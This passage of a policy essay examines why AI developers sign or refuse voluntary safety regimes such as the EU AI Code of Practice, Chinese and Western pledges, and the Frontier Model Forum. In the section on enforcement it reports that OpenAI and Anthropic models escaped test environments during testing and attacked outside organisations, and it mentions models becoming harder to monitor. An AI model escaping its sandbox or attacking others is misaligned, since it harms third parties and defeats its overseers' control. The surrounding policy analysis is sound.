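The gap analysis is cleverly designed because a company that rejects the Code ends up measuring itself against it anyway. The company could choose another method, but the AI Office would still have the Code as the obvious comparison.

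However, the extra requests only "may" happen, and the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission says they will steer its enforcement. The main benefit of signing is also smaller than some accounts suggest. Under the guidelines, only compliance with harmonised standards, the technical norms that European standards bodies draw up, gives a developer a presumption of conformity with the Act, meaning that regulators would assume it complies unless someone shows otherwise. The Code is a temporary tool until those standards exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that signing and complying with the Code also gives a developer this presumption, which the guidelines contradict. The EU has promised signatories more legal certainty, but the law firm Crowell & Moring advised clients in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) that the Code doesn't provide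 it.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model, and impose fines. For a company with turnover of €100 billion, the 3 per cent ceiling is €3 billion, so even a modest reduction in the likelihood or size of a fine would pay for a large compliance team.

The guidelines are a bit more generous to signatories on fines than Article 101 is. They allow the Commission, depending on the circumstances, to treat commitments that a company has actually carried out as a mitigating factor, which could reduce a fine by an unknown amount.

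But complying with the Code is a burden. *Frontier AI Auditing* singles out independent external evaluation, which the Code requires at least where signatories can find qualified assessors. Such assessors are scarce, so the requirement may be lighter in practice than on paper. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Code also leaves providers considerable discretion over how to comply, and that industry played a significant part in shaping it. Companies that helped write the Code and can largely decide how to carry it out should find it easier to sign.

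Potoski and Prakash identify another drawback of joining, the risk that a sponsor tightens the rules later. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, but signatories can decline the new version or withdraw, which limits that risk. However, publicly leaving would probably hurt a company's reputation more than never joining.

### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that Meta had carefully reviewed the EU's AI Code of Practice and would not sign it. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote, as quoted by Kroet in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He said the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

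Kaplan did not name the uncertainties or the measures. The rest of the statement cited "Stop the Clock", a petition in which, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) reports, 40 large businesses had asked for a pause in implementing the rules. Kaplan shared their worry that over-reach would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe and hold back European companies that build on it. But the petition was about the AI Act rather than the Code, so much of the statement is a complaint about the law, which refusing the Code does not change.

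Meta may have had the copyright chapter in mind, which xAI also turned down. In 2024 Meta had joined Spotify, SAP, Ericsson and Klarna in a letter about European regulation, and complained that inconsistent decisions left it unsure what data it could use to train its models. It may also have objected to the safety chapter, which is by far the longest and gives outsiders access. These are guesses, and Meta does not appear to have published a more detailed list of objections since.

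The Commission replies that the Code cannot go beyond the Act, because the Code creates no obligations. But Kaplan's complaint is reasonable on one reading. The Code's rules on access for independent evaluators are far more specific than the duty to evaluate in Article 55, and a company might argue in court that the Act requires less. Signing the Code makes that argument awkward. So for a company that expects to dispute what the law means, C is higher than the Commission's reply implies.

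Staying outside the Code placed little burden on Meta in July 2025. Fines were more than a year away, and Meta had until August 2027 to bring the models it had already released into compliance. The Code also had no deadline for signing, so Meta could refuse, watch how the AI Office treated other developers, and sign later if that looked better. Kaplan's statement came out on the same day as the guidelines that described the burdens of staying outside, which suggests that those burdens did not weigh heavily in the decision.

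Meta signed the separate code on AI-generated content in 2026, which also fits this view. This shows that Meta decides on each European voluntary code separately, but it doesn't show that cost was the deciding factor each time.

### The Muse models and the open-source exemption

Meta's position became more exposed in 2026, when it replaced its older models with a new family called Muse. It released the first, Muse Spark, in April without publishing the weights. Muse Spark 1.3 followed on 2 September. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but hadn't decided about 1.3. On 12 October, Meta released Muse Wonder, which it sells to developers through its own interface. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, claimed that it equals ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal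 work.

Whether Meta releases a model's weights openly affects its duties under the AI Act only if the model is less advanced. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, argued more broadly that this choice decides what Meta's duties are. The Act's open-source exemption lifts two documentation duties and the duty of foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU. It doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If Muse Wonder is as good as Meta says, Meta must meet the full set of duties for it in Europe, whether or not its weights are open.

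The exemption could help with Meta's smaller models, such as one with 30 billion parameters that Meta trained to imitate a larger model and whose weights it has published. Besides published weights, the European Commission requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model free of charge. The licence may include proportionate safety restrictions, but it doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or has a rule that applies once a product has more than a certain number of users. Meta's licence for its earlier Llama models had such a rule for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

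Meta now has new models that must comply at once, no exemption for its flagship, and a regulator that can fine it. It also cannot cite the Code to show that it complies. If developers sign when they benefit, Meta has a much stronger reason to sign than it did in July 2025. Yet it was still not on the list in September 2026, a month after the fines began. Meta may expect weak enforcement, or it may find a very public refusal hard to reverse, but nobody would have listed either factor beforehand.

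### Google, Mistral and Black Forest Labs

Google announced on 30 July 2025, twelve days after Meta's refusal, that it would sign. Its objections were more specific than Meta's. *Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Kent Walker's concern that departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets could chill AI development in Europe. The first is close to Kaplan's complaint that the Code goes beyond the law. Because the two companies made similar objections but only Google signed, the objections can't be what decided it, and something else must have outweighed them at Google.

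The size of the European market may partly explain why Google and OpenAI signed the EU's AI Code of Practice. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025) reports Google's estimate that AI could be worth €1.4 trillion a year to Europe by 2034, and Google's Kent Walker stressed prompt and widespread deployment. OpenAI similarly regarded the Code as a workable way to meet EU rules and grow in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. But Meta also has a very large European business, so market size alone doesn't explain why they signed and Meta refused.

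What a company sells, and to whom, separates signers from holdouts better. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM sell AI to other businesses through their cloud divisions. Cohere, ServiceNow and WRITER, which also signed, sell mainly to companies. Business customers' lawyers ask for proof of compliance, and a signature is an easy answer. In July 2025 Meta mostly put its AI into its own apps or gave the weights away, and people using a chatbot in WhatsApp don't ask whether its maker has signed anything, so G was small for Meta.

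None of these companies has given this as its reason, and the view doesn't fit Nvidia or Alibaba, which sell to businesses and haven't signed. If it is right, Meta's customers should start asking for the same assurance that Google's do, now that Meta sells developers access to Muse Wonder, and Meta's reluctance should weaken. If Meta still hasn't signed after a year or two of selling models in Europe, this version of the view is probably wrong.

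Mistral and Black Forest Labs both signed the whole Code, even though they publish weights for some of their models. Their decisions are some evidence against a different idea, that the Code favors companies that keep their models closed over those that publish weights. Some of its safety measures are harder to carry out for models with published weights, because the developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded or monitor how they use them.

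Mistral is an especially telling example because it too had asked the EU to delay the AI Act, by two years, but signed the Code after the Commission declined. Meta held much the same opinion of the law and did not sign. As a French company that sells to European firms and public bodies, Mistral has a lot to gain from a good reputation with European regulators, and it can hardly move its main market elsewhere.

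Black Forest Labs is weaker evidence, because signing probably required much less of it. It makes image models, which are unlikely to carry systemic risk, so the Act's heaviest duties probably don't apply to it. According to the European Commission's answers on the signing procedure, a provider with no systemic-risk model, and no plan to build one, can choose to sign the safety chapter and then specifies which of its models it will cover. A small developer can therefore appear on the same list as OpenAI with a much lighter burden. On the club theory, that makes signing attractive, which may explain why so many of the Code's signatories are small European firms. Black Forest Labs also didn't have to face the measures that would be hardest for Meta, even though it publishes weights.

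### Whether signing buys lighter scrutiny

All of this assumes that signatories really do get easier treatment. The first companies to feel the Commission's new powers were both signatories.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies by 1 August, the day before its enforcement powers began.

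By mid-October the AI Office had moved to formal requests for information, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated as the first test of the rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, the office sent the requests after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

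The Commission asked more questions in November. According to a Commission spokesperson cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes the Commission's more cautious reply that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

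A signature may still be worth something. The requests followed particular hacks, and the AI Office would have looked odd if it had ignored them. A fair comparison needs a holdout with a similar incident, and there isn't an obvious one. The Commission promised signatories a simpler routine and some trust, but not immunity. Similarly, the regulators whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed about ISO 14001 respected the certificate, but one said that very few regulators would give a certified facility "an auto pass".

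The Code also covers security and external evaluation in detail. A signatory gives the AI Office its safety framework and model reports, so after an accident an official can check whether the company kept the promises in them. The Commission may have meant roughly this when it said it would focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Potoski and Prakash describe a similar drawback of ISO 14001, whose audits could uncover a company's own violations. Signing therefore probably lowers a company's burden when nothing goes wrong, but it might raise it after an accident.

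The legal basis for the investigations is also in doubt, which bears on Meta's complaint. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disputed the Act's reach in October. If the lawyers are right, the Code's requirements for models still in testing go beyond the Act, and Kaplan had a point. If the Commission is right, a developer that didn't sign would have to take the same care without the Code's guidance.

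Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. In an open letter, a group of civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to enforce both the Act and the Code fully, including by fining companies and removing models from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what developers report, because the heaviest duties currently rely on companies' own declarations. More checking would make the Code more burdensome for a signatory that had expected none, and would make staying outside it riskier for Meta.

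The Commission has said that it may be more lenient with a company that has carried out its commitments under the Code, but it has never had to decide how much this would reduce a fine. A fine against OpenAI or Anthropic could be the first to show the size of the reduction.

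## The view that developers follow their home government

One rival explanation holds that a developer's answer depends mainly on which government is asking, and that developers agree far more often when it is their own. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent all signed the Chinese AIIA commitments but not the similar Seoul commitments. If developers weighed only what a text asks of them and what they get in return, the two should have appealed to these companies about equally.

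Home governments have a lot of bargaining power. They can buy a company's products or ban their export, open an antitrust case, or resist a parliament's push for stricter rules. A company that ignores an invitation from another country's minister usually loses only some goodwill and publicity.

### What ties the AIIA to the Chinese state

The AIIA is formally an industry association, but the Chinese state set it up. It described itself as "driven by the market and dominated by companies", and 511 of the 567 members on its list in March 2020 were companies. According to *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021), the economic planning commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator led a group of institutions in founding it in October 2017. Its job was to help carry out the national AI plan that China's cabinet had issued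 that year.

The state is also best represented where the alliance makes its decisions. In 2020, state-owned enterprises and government bodies made up nearly half of the vice-chairs, the top tier of membership, compared with 19 per cent of board members and 9 per cent of ordinary members. One vice-chair was China Mobile, a state-owned telephone operator that later signed the safety commitments. Luong and Arnold conclude that when the priorities of the central government and the industry differ, the alliance's activities probably reflect the government's more. They caution that state-owned firms don't follow every order from above. Their figures are also more than six years old.

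The government has also used the alliance to fund companies. iDeepWise, a small company, won its medical AI competition in 2018 and received a cash prize, three years of research subsidies and an investment from a state-backed fund, worth about $4 million in total. That much money can decide whether a start-up survives, but it is insignificant to Alibaba, so subsidies can't be why the largest companies take part.

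The attraction for large Chinese companies is more likely a say in future rules. CAICT officials led the AIIA working groups whose recommendations later fed into binding rules. A large company that stayed away would have less influence over rules it would have to obey anyway. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent were all members by 2020, so the 2024 request to make safety commitments came from a body they had belonged to for years.

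Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reports that CAICT also asked the signatories to send in details of their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025, less than three months after they signed. CAICT pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks and encouraged them to share their own methods for evaluating risk. The request had no legal force and doesn't show whether the companies complied, but few Chinese companies would want to be the one that didn't answer the ministry's academy.

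### Why DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent signed only at home

Singer reports that the people behind the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit. He doesn't name the companies, but only Zhipu signed, so at least one other must have declined or let the invitation lapse. The lack of an invitation therefore can't easily explain why all the other Chinese companies didn't sign. Singer adds that their absence did not necessarily come from a lack of interest.

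Singer's account of how China adopts foreign ideas suggests another possible explanation. He argues that an idea lasts in Chinese policy only if officials can trace it to Chinese roots, so the government often launches a domestic version, in the Party's own vocabulary, before it accepts an international one. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the governments' statement from the first AI safety summit. On this reading, a large Chinese company had good reason to wait in May 2024, because no Chinese version of the promises existed yet. By December there was one, backed by the ministry.

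Alibaba and Tencent had particular reason to be careful because both had been through the government's crackdown on technology companies, in which Alibaba paid a record antitrust fine in 2021. Signing a foreign text without a clear signal from Beijing would have been a small risk for almost no gain. DeepSeek's position changed just before the Seoul list reopened. By late January 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, had invited its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on the draft of the government's annual work report. With that recognition at home, DeepSeek didn't need the credibility of being listed on a British government web page.

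This is all inference, and there are two things wrong with it.

One difference between the texts is that only the Seoul text has red lines, which Alibaba might have disliked whoever was hosting. The texts are similar enough to make the comparison interesting, but too different to isolate the effect of the host.

If Chinese companies were waiting for a domestic version, they should have joined the Seoul list once they had it. In January 2025, Singer hoped that more of them would join at the Paris summit the following month, and conditions were favorable. Concordia AI notes that China sent a vice premier as Xi Jinping's special representative and signed the summit's closing statement, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list that week, but the other fourteen Chinese companies that had signed only the domestic text did not. Chinese institutions,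 including CAICT, used the same summit to announce the China AI Safety & Development Association, which they described as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. That fits a preference for building a domestic version over joining a foreign one, though universities and think tanks made that choice rather than companies.

No order from Beijing to stay off the Seoul list has come to light. The home-government view could still be true without one, as long as companies could guess which signatures would draw officials' attention.

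### Why Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both

These three companies show that Beijing did not forbid a foreign pledge with red lines. None seems to have published its reasons, so what follows is a guess based on their circumstances.

All three were start-ups that had more to gain abroad than a large company with an established home market. MiniMax runs Talkie, a chatbot app aimed at users outside China. Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, founded 01.AI. Zhipu, which Singer ranks third in China among sellers of language models to businesses, drew investment from a Saudi Aramco fund around the time of the Seoul summit. Appearing on a list with OpenAI and Google would have helped each of them look like an international company. Because they were small, they would also have attracted less official notice if joining had been poorly received at home.

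MiniMax and 01.AI also fit Singer's sequence, since both signed the domestic text first and the foreign one six weeks later. Zhipu signed the foreign text first. If it signed at Seoul to win goodwill in the West, it gained very little, because in January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to it.

Alibaba is the weak point in this explanation, because it sells cloud computing across Asia and beyond and could have used the same credential. So the idea that start-ups look abroad accounts for the three that signed more fully than for the developers that didn't.

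### The pledges of 2026

The view is hard to test in China because the state is involved in almost everything there. Western developers make a better test, and in 2026 several hosts asked them for promises within a few months of each other.

The first pledges came at the Indian government's AI summit in New Delhi in February. They have little bearing on whether developers follow their home government, because they covered sharing anonymised data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages, which hardly any developer would object to. The signatories included Indian companies such as Sarvam as well as foreign developers. The three later pledges dealt with safety more directly.

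| Pledge | Convener | Main promises | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (September) | The White House | Safety teams, internal controls, outside evaluation, an independent board-level review committee | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (November) | President Emmanuel Macron | Ways to shut models down, independent evaluation, sharing warnings of serious incidents | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
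| Dumfries House Principles (December) | King Charles III, through the Ditchley Foundation | Ten general principles, including human accountability and "prudence at the frontier" | No list of signatories; participants came from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others |

The White House text followed a roundtable between President Trump and the companies' chiefs at the end of September. Trump called the text "morally binding", and Duball notes that the administration announced no means of enforcing it. Under the text, companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and they give their oversight staff enough authority to keep a model from breaking into other systems. An independent board-level committee reviews internal progress reports.

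As in China, the home government followed up with deadlines. By early December the White House task force had agreed with the developers on deadlines of 31 December for safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators, and 31 January 2027 for internal controls and review committees. LaCasse adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them.

Companies had a reason to agree to the pledge in Washington that had little to do with its wording. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI and Congress is deadlocked, so the pledge takes the place of a law. A developer that wanted to avoid federal legislation would want the pledge to look well supported. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented it as a start and said it wouldn't be the only thing the companies did.

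### Washington and Paris compared

Google, Meta and xAI signed in Washington and did not sign in Paris six weeks later. Nor did Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both.

This is the best American evidence for the home-government view, because the two texts have a lot in common. Both call for outside evaluation. The Paris Call adds shutdown mechanisms and the sharing of alerts after serious incidents, but Stanciuc reports that it contains no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. Google had already accepted stricter rules on evaluation and incidents in the EU Code, so it is very unlikely to have found the Paris ones too burdensome. Who was asking and how signing would look at home seem likelier reasons for its decision.

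A comparison with 2024 strengthens this argument. Google, Meta and xAI all accepted the Seoul commitments that year, which two foreign governments convened. Joe Biden was president then, and the White House had been collecting very similar promises itself. By November 2026 their home government was hostile to foreign rules on AI, and the same three companies stayed off a foreign list. Nvidia is a partial exception, since it joined the Seoul list in February 2025, less than three weeks after Trump took office.

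But in Paris, eight of the ten companies signed the Call when their home governments hadn't, which contradicts the simplest version of the view, that developers sign what their own governments sign. The six countries that signed were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and only Mistral (French) and Cohere (Canadian) come from any of them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face are American, Black Forest Labs is German, Domyn is Italian, Sakana AI is Japanese and Synthesia is British.

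Someone who holds the view can answer that a government can decline to sign an agreement without forbidding its companies to join. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the Paris discussions even though the United States didn't sign, so OpenAI and Anthropic weren't defying their government. This leaves the weaker claim that a developer nearly always accepts its own government's invitation and treats a foreign one as optional.

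That version fits many cases. Seventeen Chinese companies signed at home, and only three of them signed anywhere else. Even Apple, which is absent from all four main regimes, signed the Biden White House's commitments. Meta and xAI, the only two developers that have publicly turned down any part of a regime, are American, and the regime in both cases was European.

Microsoft fits this view poorly. It signed in Paris and took part in the Dumfries House work, but it isn't on the White House list. Amazon isn't either, and it is unclear whether the White House asked them. Lists of signatories in general depend partly on whom the host invited. The host also chooses the text, often after talking to the companies it knows best, and a home government probably knows better than a foreign one what its own companies will accept. Some companies that seem loyal to their home government may have signed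 because the text suited them.

### Whether Meta and xAI signed the Dumfries House Principles

Neither company is among the names on record, but it is doubtful that anyone signed in the usual sense. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says that "participants" from six named companies "and other major technology companies" contributed to the text. Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) states that the principles have no list of signatories. LaCasse, relaying the BBC, does call Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, but the foundation is the better authority because it wrote the text, and its announcement doesn't use the word.

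So Meta could be one of the unnamed "other" companies. There is slightly more evidence about xAI. The King began the process with a meeting at Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland, on 17 September. *Musk skips King's AI safety summit with world's biggest tech chiefs* (Koopman, 2026) reported that Elon Musk would not attend, although he had backed calls for greater oversight of advanced AI. About two weeks later, xAI signed the White House text. Musk may have been busy, and xAI could have sent someone else. Still, this pattern fits the home-government view, and one would not have expected it from Musk's stated opinions about AI risk.

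Google and Nvidia, which had stayed out of the Paris Call, did take part. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went to Dumfries House in person, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was "honoured" to take part in a discussion convened by the King. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI, interviewed in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), attributed the King's success partly to the glamour of Buckingham Palace and partly to Britain's position outside the contest between the United States and China. If he is right, the host does matter, but for reasons other than being the developer's home government.

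The text was also easy to accept. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a set of values and limits against which companies and governments can judge their own choices, rather than a system of regulation. The notes under each principle are the most concrete part. *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (Thesis9, 2026) highlights one under which people could appeal to a human being when AI is involved in the most serious decisions about health, justice, education or security. Google DeepMind is also based in London, so the UK was the home country for part of Google. We can't tell from Dumfries House whether the undemanding text, the royal host or Google's British ties drew the company in.

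Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who had called for full enforcement of the AI Act, welcomed the principles but complained, according to Thesis9's summary, that governments have been courting AI companies with incentives while the companies themselves warn about their products. His complaint complicates the view that companies follow governments, because when a president or a king needs the companies' participation, it isn't obvious who is following whom.

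### The objection from the EU Code

The Code is the strongest counterexample to this view. The US government openly disliked European AI rules. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to the draft Code. Three months later, six of the ten American developers compared earlier accepted the whole text, and xAI accepted one chapter.

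The US government also does not seem to have held signing the Code against these companies. Of the six companies that signed at the White House in September 2026, three were full signatories of the Code and one was a partial signatory. The other two were Meta and Nvidia.

The usual reply is that the Code differs from the pledges because the AI Act applies with or without a signature. An American company that refused the Code to please its government would still have to follow the Act's rules. The pledges of 2026 have no law behind them, and a company that stays out of the Paris Call has no further duty to the French president. On this account, companies' decisions about the pledges show whose invitation they care about, while their decisions to sign the Code show mainly that they prefer to deal with a regulator on predictable terms.

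This reply is fair, and it explains how Google could sign in Brussels and not in Paris, but it weakens the view. If a foreign government's power to fine can outweigh the disapproval of the home government, then companies are responding to power over them. The home government usually has the most power over a company, which is why the view is often right. The explanation then starts to merge with the one about costs and benefits, because a government's favour or displeasure becomes one more factor for a company to weigh.

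The Chinese developers are also a problem for the reply. The AI Act covers their models in Europe too, so if the law drew developers to the Code, some of them should have signed, and none has. Zhipu and MiniMax are the oddest cases, because they accepted a foreign pledge with no law behind it but not the Code, which has one. They may doubt that the Commission could collect a fine from a company with few assets in Europe, or they may think Beijing would object much more to their handing safety reports to a foreign regulator than to their signing a general statement in Seoul. The second possibility would save the home-government view for China, but there is no direct evidence for it.

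Unlike the cost explanation, this view helps explain why Meta still didn't sign the Code when staying outside became more expensive during 2026. The refusal makes more sense if Meta values its standing in Washington, where refusing European rules is popular. However, Joel Kaplan appealed to European businesses in his July 2025 statement and didn't mention the US government, and Google has kept good relations with the same White House after signing.

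A better test may come in 2027. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to reach a global agreement on AI, which leaders would ratify in Manchester that November. If developers follow their home government, and the United States backs an agreement that asks them for much the same things as the Paris Call did, Google, Meta and xAI should sign it. If they hold out despite American backing, they probably stayed out of the Paris Call more because of its promises than because of Macron.

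## The view that safety culture and reputation decide who joins

When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign the EU Code, the first reason it gave was that the Code advances transparency, safety and accountability, "values that have long been championed by Anthropic". It added that the Code's safety requirements build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it had first published almost two years earlier. If companies mean what they write in such announcements, the developers that join a regime are mostly those that already do what it requires.

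Fear for the industry's reputation could also lead developers to join. After a serious AI accident, the public may not distinguish much between the company responsible and its competitors, so a careful developer has a reason to draw the others into a common set of rules. But if safety culture decides who joins, the most careful developers should join first, whereas if reputation decides, those with the most to lose should join, and some of them will want a good name to cover their poor records.

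The best argument that safety culture decides who joins is the record of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both had published a safety framework by the end of 2023, before the Seoul commitments required one. Both helped found the Forum and have since joined the Seoul commitments, the whole Code, and the 2026 pledges in Washington and Paris. No other developer has joined all five. The Paris Call matters most to this argument because it gave them no legal benefit and their government didn't sign it.

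### What the signatories said

OpenAI made an argument like Anthropic's in its announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*. It wrote that signing "reinforces many of the industry-leading safety and transparency measures we have pioneered". Its examples included its safety framework, reports on the risks of each major model, and a network of outside experts who attack its models to find weaknesses.

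The passage on safety comes near the end, after a much longer one about business. OpenAI counted EU countries among its largest markets, reported that it had offered to join consortia building large data centres in Europe, and planned to use the Code "as a springboard" for an infrastructure campaign. Both passages are public relations, so neither settles why OpenAI signed, but the greater space given to business doesn't suggest that safety culture was the main reason.

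Google didn't make the argument, although it had helped found the Frontier Model Forum two years before. Its announcement, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, was mostly about access to AI tools and Europe's economy. The only praise it gave the final text was for being better for innovation than the first draft.

Anthropic's statement suggests another reason for signing. Anthropic praised flexible rules and said it had revised its own policy several times, most recently to clarify which attackers its security standard covers. The Code lets a signatory keep revising its framework as long as it informs the AI Office. Anthropic might have been less keen on a text that fixed the thresholds for it, even if the text matched its values.

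This view is hard to separate from the one about costs, because a developer that already does the required work has less left to do if it signs. The two are easier to tell apart when a developer with weak safety practices joins a demanding regime. Mistral may be such a case. It signed the whole Code, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it the lowest score of nine developers, well below Meta, which had refused to sign. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and scores companies partly on what they disclose, so a small company may score lower than it deserves. Still, Mistral's European customers explain its signature more easily than its safety culture does.

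### How the Frontier Model Forum picks its members

The Forum should be the best place to look for safety culture, because it is the only one of the four regimes that asks companies for evidence of it before they join. The capability and safety parts of its test have changed in opposite directions.

The capability requirement for membership has become easier to meet. According to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the company's copy of the 2023 launch statement, members had to "develop and deploy" frontier models. When Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the Forum said they had shown they were "actively building toward or deploying" such models. It now asks for the means to "develop or deploy at scale". The newer wordings suit a company like Amazon, whose cloud business sells other developers' models alongside its own.

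The Frontier Model Forum's safety requirement for members was at first a "strong commitment" to safety. The Forum has since replaced that phrase with a list of specific evidence, such as a review process that can delay a release. Amazon and Meta had to show a record of building safeguards into their development process, but the Forum hasn't published what they submitted. Member firms make up the Forum's board, so an applicant's competitors oversee the body that judges it.

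Meta was not in the Forum at the start. In 2023 Futurism listed it among the notable absentees and called the Forum mostly symbolic because no government could enforce its rules. Ten months later Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the Forum would allow Meta to "continue that work" on a safer and open AI ecosystem. His statement is close to the simplest form of the safety-culture view. Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, spoke of AI that "our customers trust", which sounds more like a concern for reputation.

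Members have since taken on one activity beyond workshops and fees. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), attempts to attack the models, and dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. In a group of six, a developer with poor safeguards would probably stand out, and that may do more to keep members careful than the membership terms do.

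The Forum also has commercial uses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation, in which a competitor extracts a model's answers, against its terms of service, to improve its own model. Stopping this protects the members' revenue, so a developer could want to join for that reason alone, whatever it thought about safety.

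### Why the Forum's list is hard to read

xAI, Mistral and all the leading Chinese developers are outside the Forum. On an open list, such as the one for the EU Code, a missing name reflects the company's own decision. Since the Forum chooses its members and doesn't say who has applied, an absence from its list is no evidence of a weak safety culture or of a lack of interest.

The list of companies that did join can mislead too. The Forum requires a safety record for admission, so its members should have better records than other developers even if safety-minded developers are no keener to join. The Future of Life Institute graded four of the six members, and they took the top four places. This suggests that the Forum's test picks out real differences between developers, but it can't show that safety culture made those companies want to join.

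Selecting members also helps the Forum because a regime that takes everyone may attract the companies that most need a better reputation, as happened in the chemical industry.

### Responsible Care

The share of people with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The most damaging event was the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Industry polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so a firm acting alone could do little to improve its reputation. Nash found that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries the public regards as unsafe or untrustworthy, such as the chemical industry.

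In 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its codes covered more than 100 management practices, such as preparing for emergencies and checking how customers handle products. They required firms to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. Each firm set its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year, and sent in the result, signed by its chief executive. A board member described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but it didn't expel any in the programme's first decade.

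King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether Responsible Care had worked. Its data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and came from the reports American factories must file with the government on their releases of certain toxic chemicals. About 130 of the firms took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The members were mostly large and owned roughly a third of the plants.

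Comparing raw totals would have been unfair to large firms and to those that make dirtier products, so King and Lenox adjusted the figures. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated what a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit that year. A plant's relative emissions were RE = E − E*, where E is what the plant emitted and E* is the estimate. A positive number means the plant was dirtier than similar plants. A firm's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

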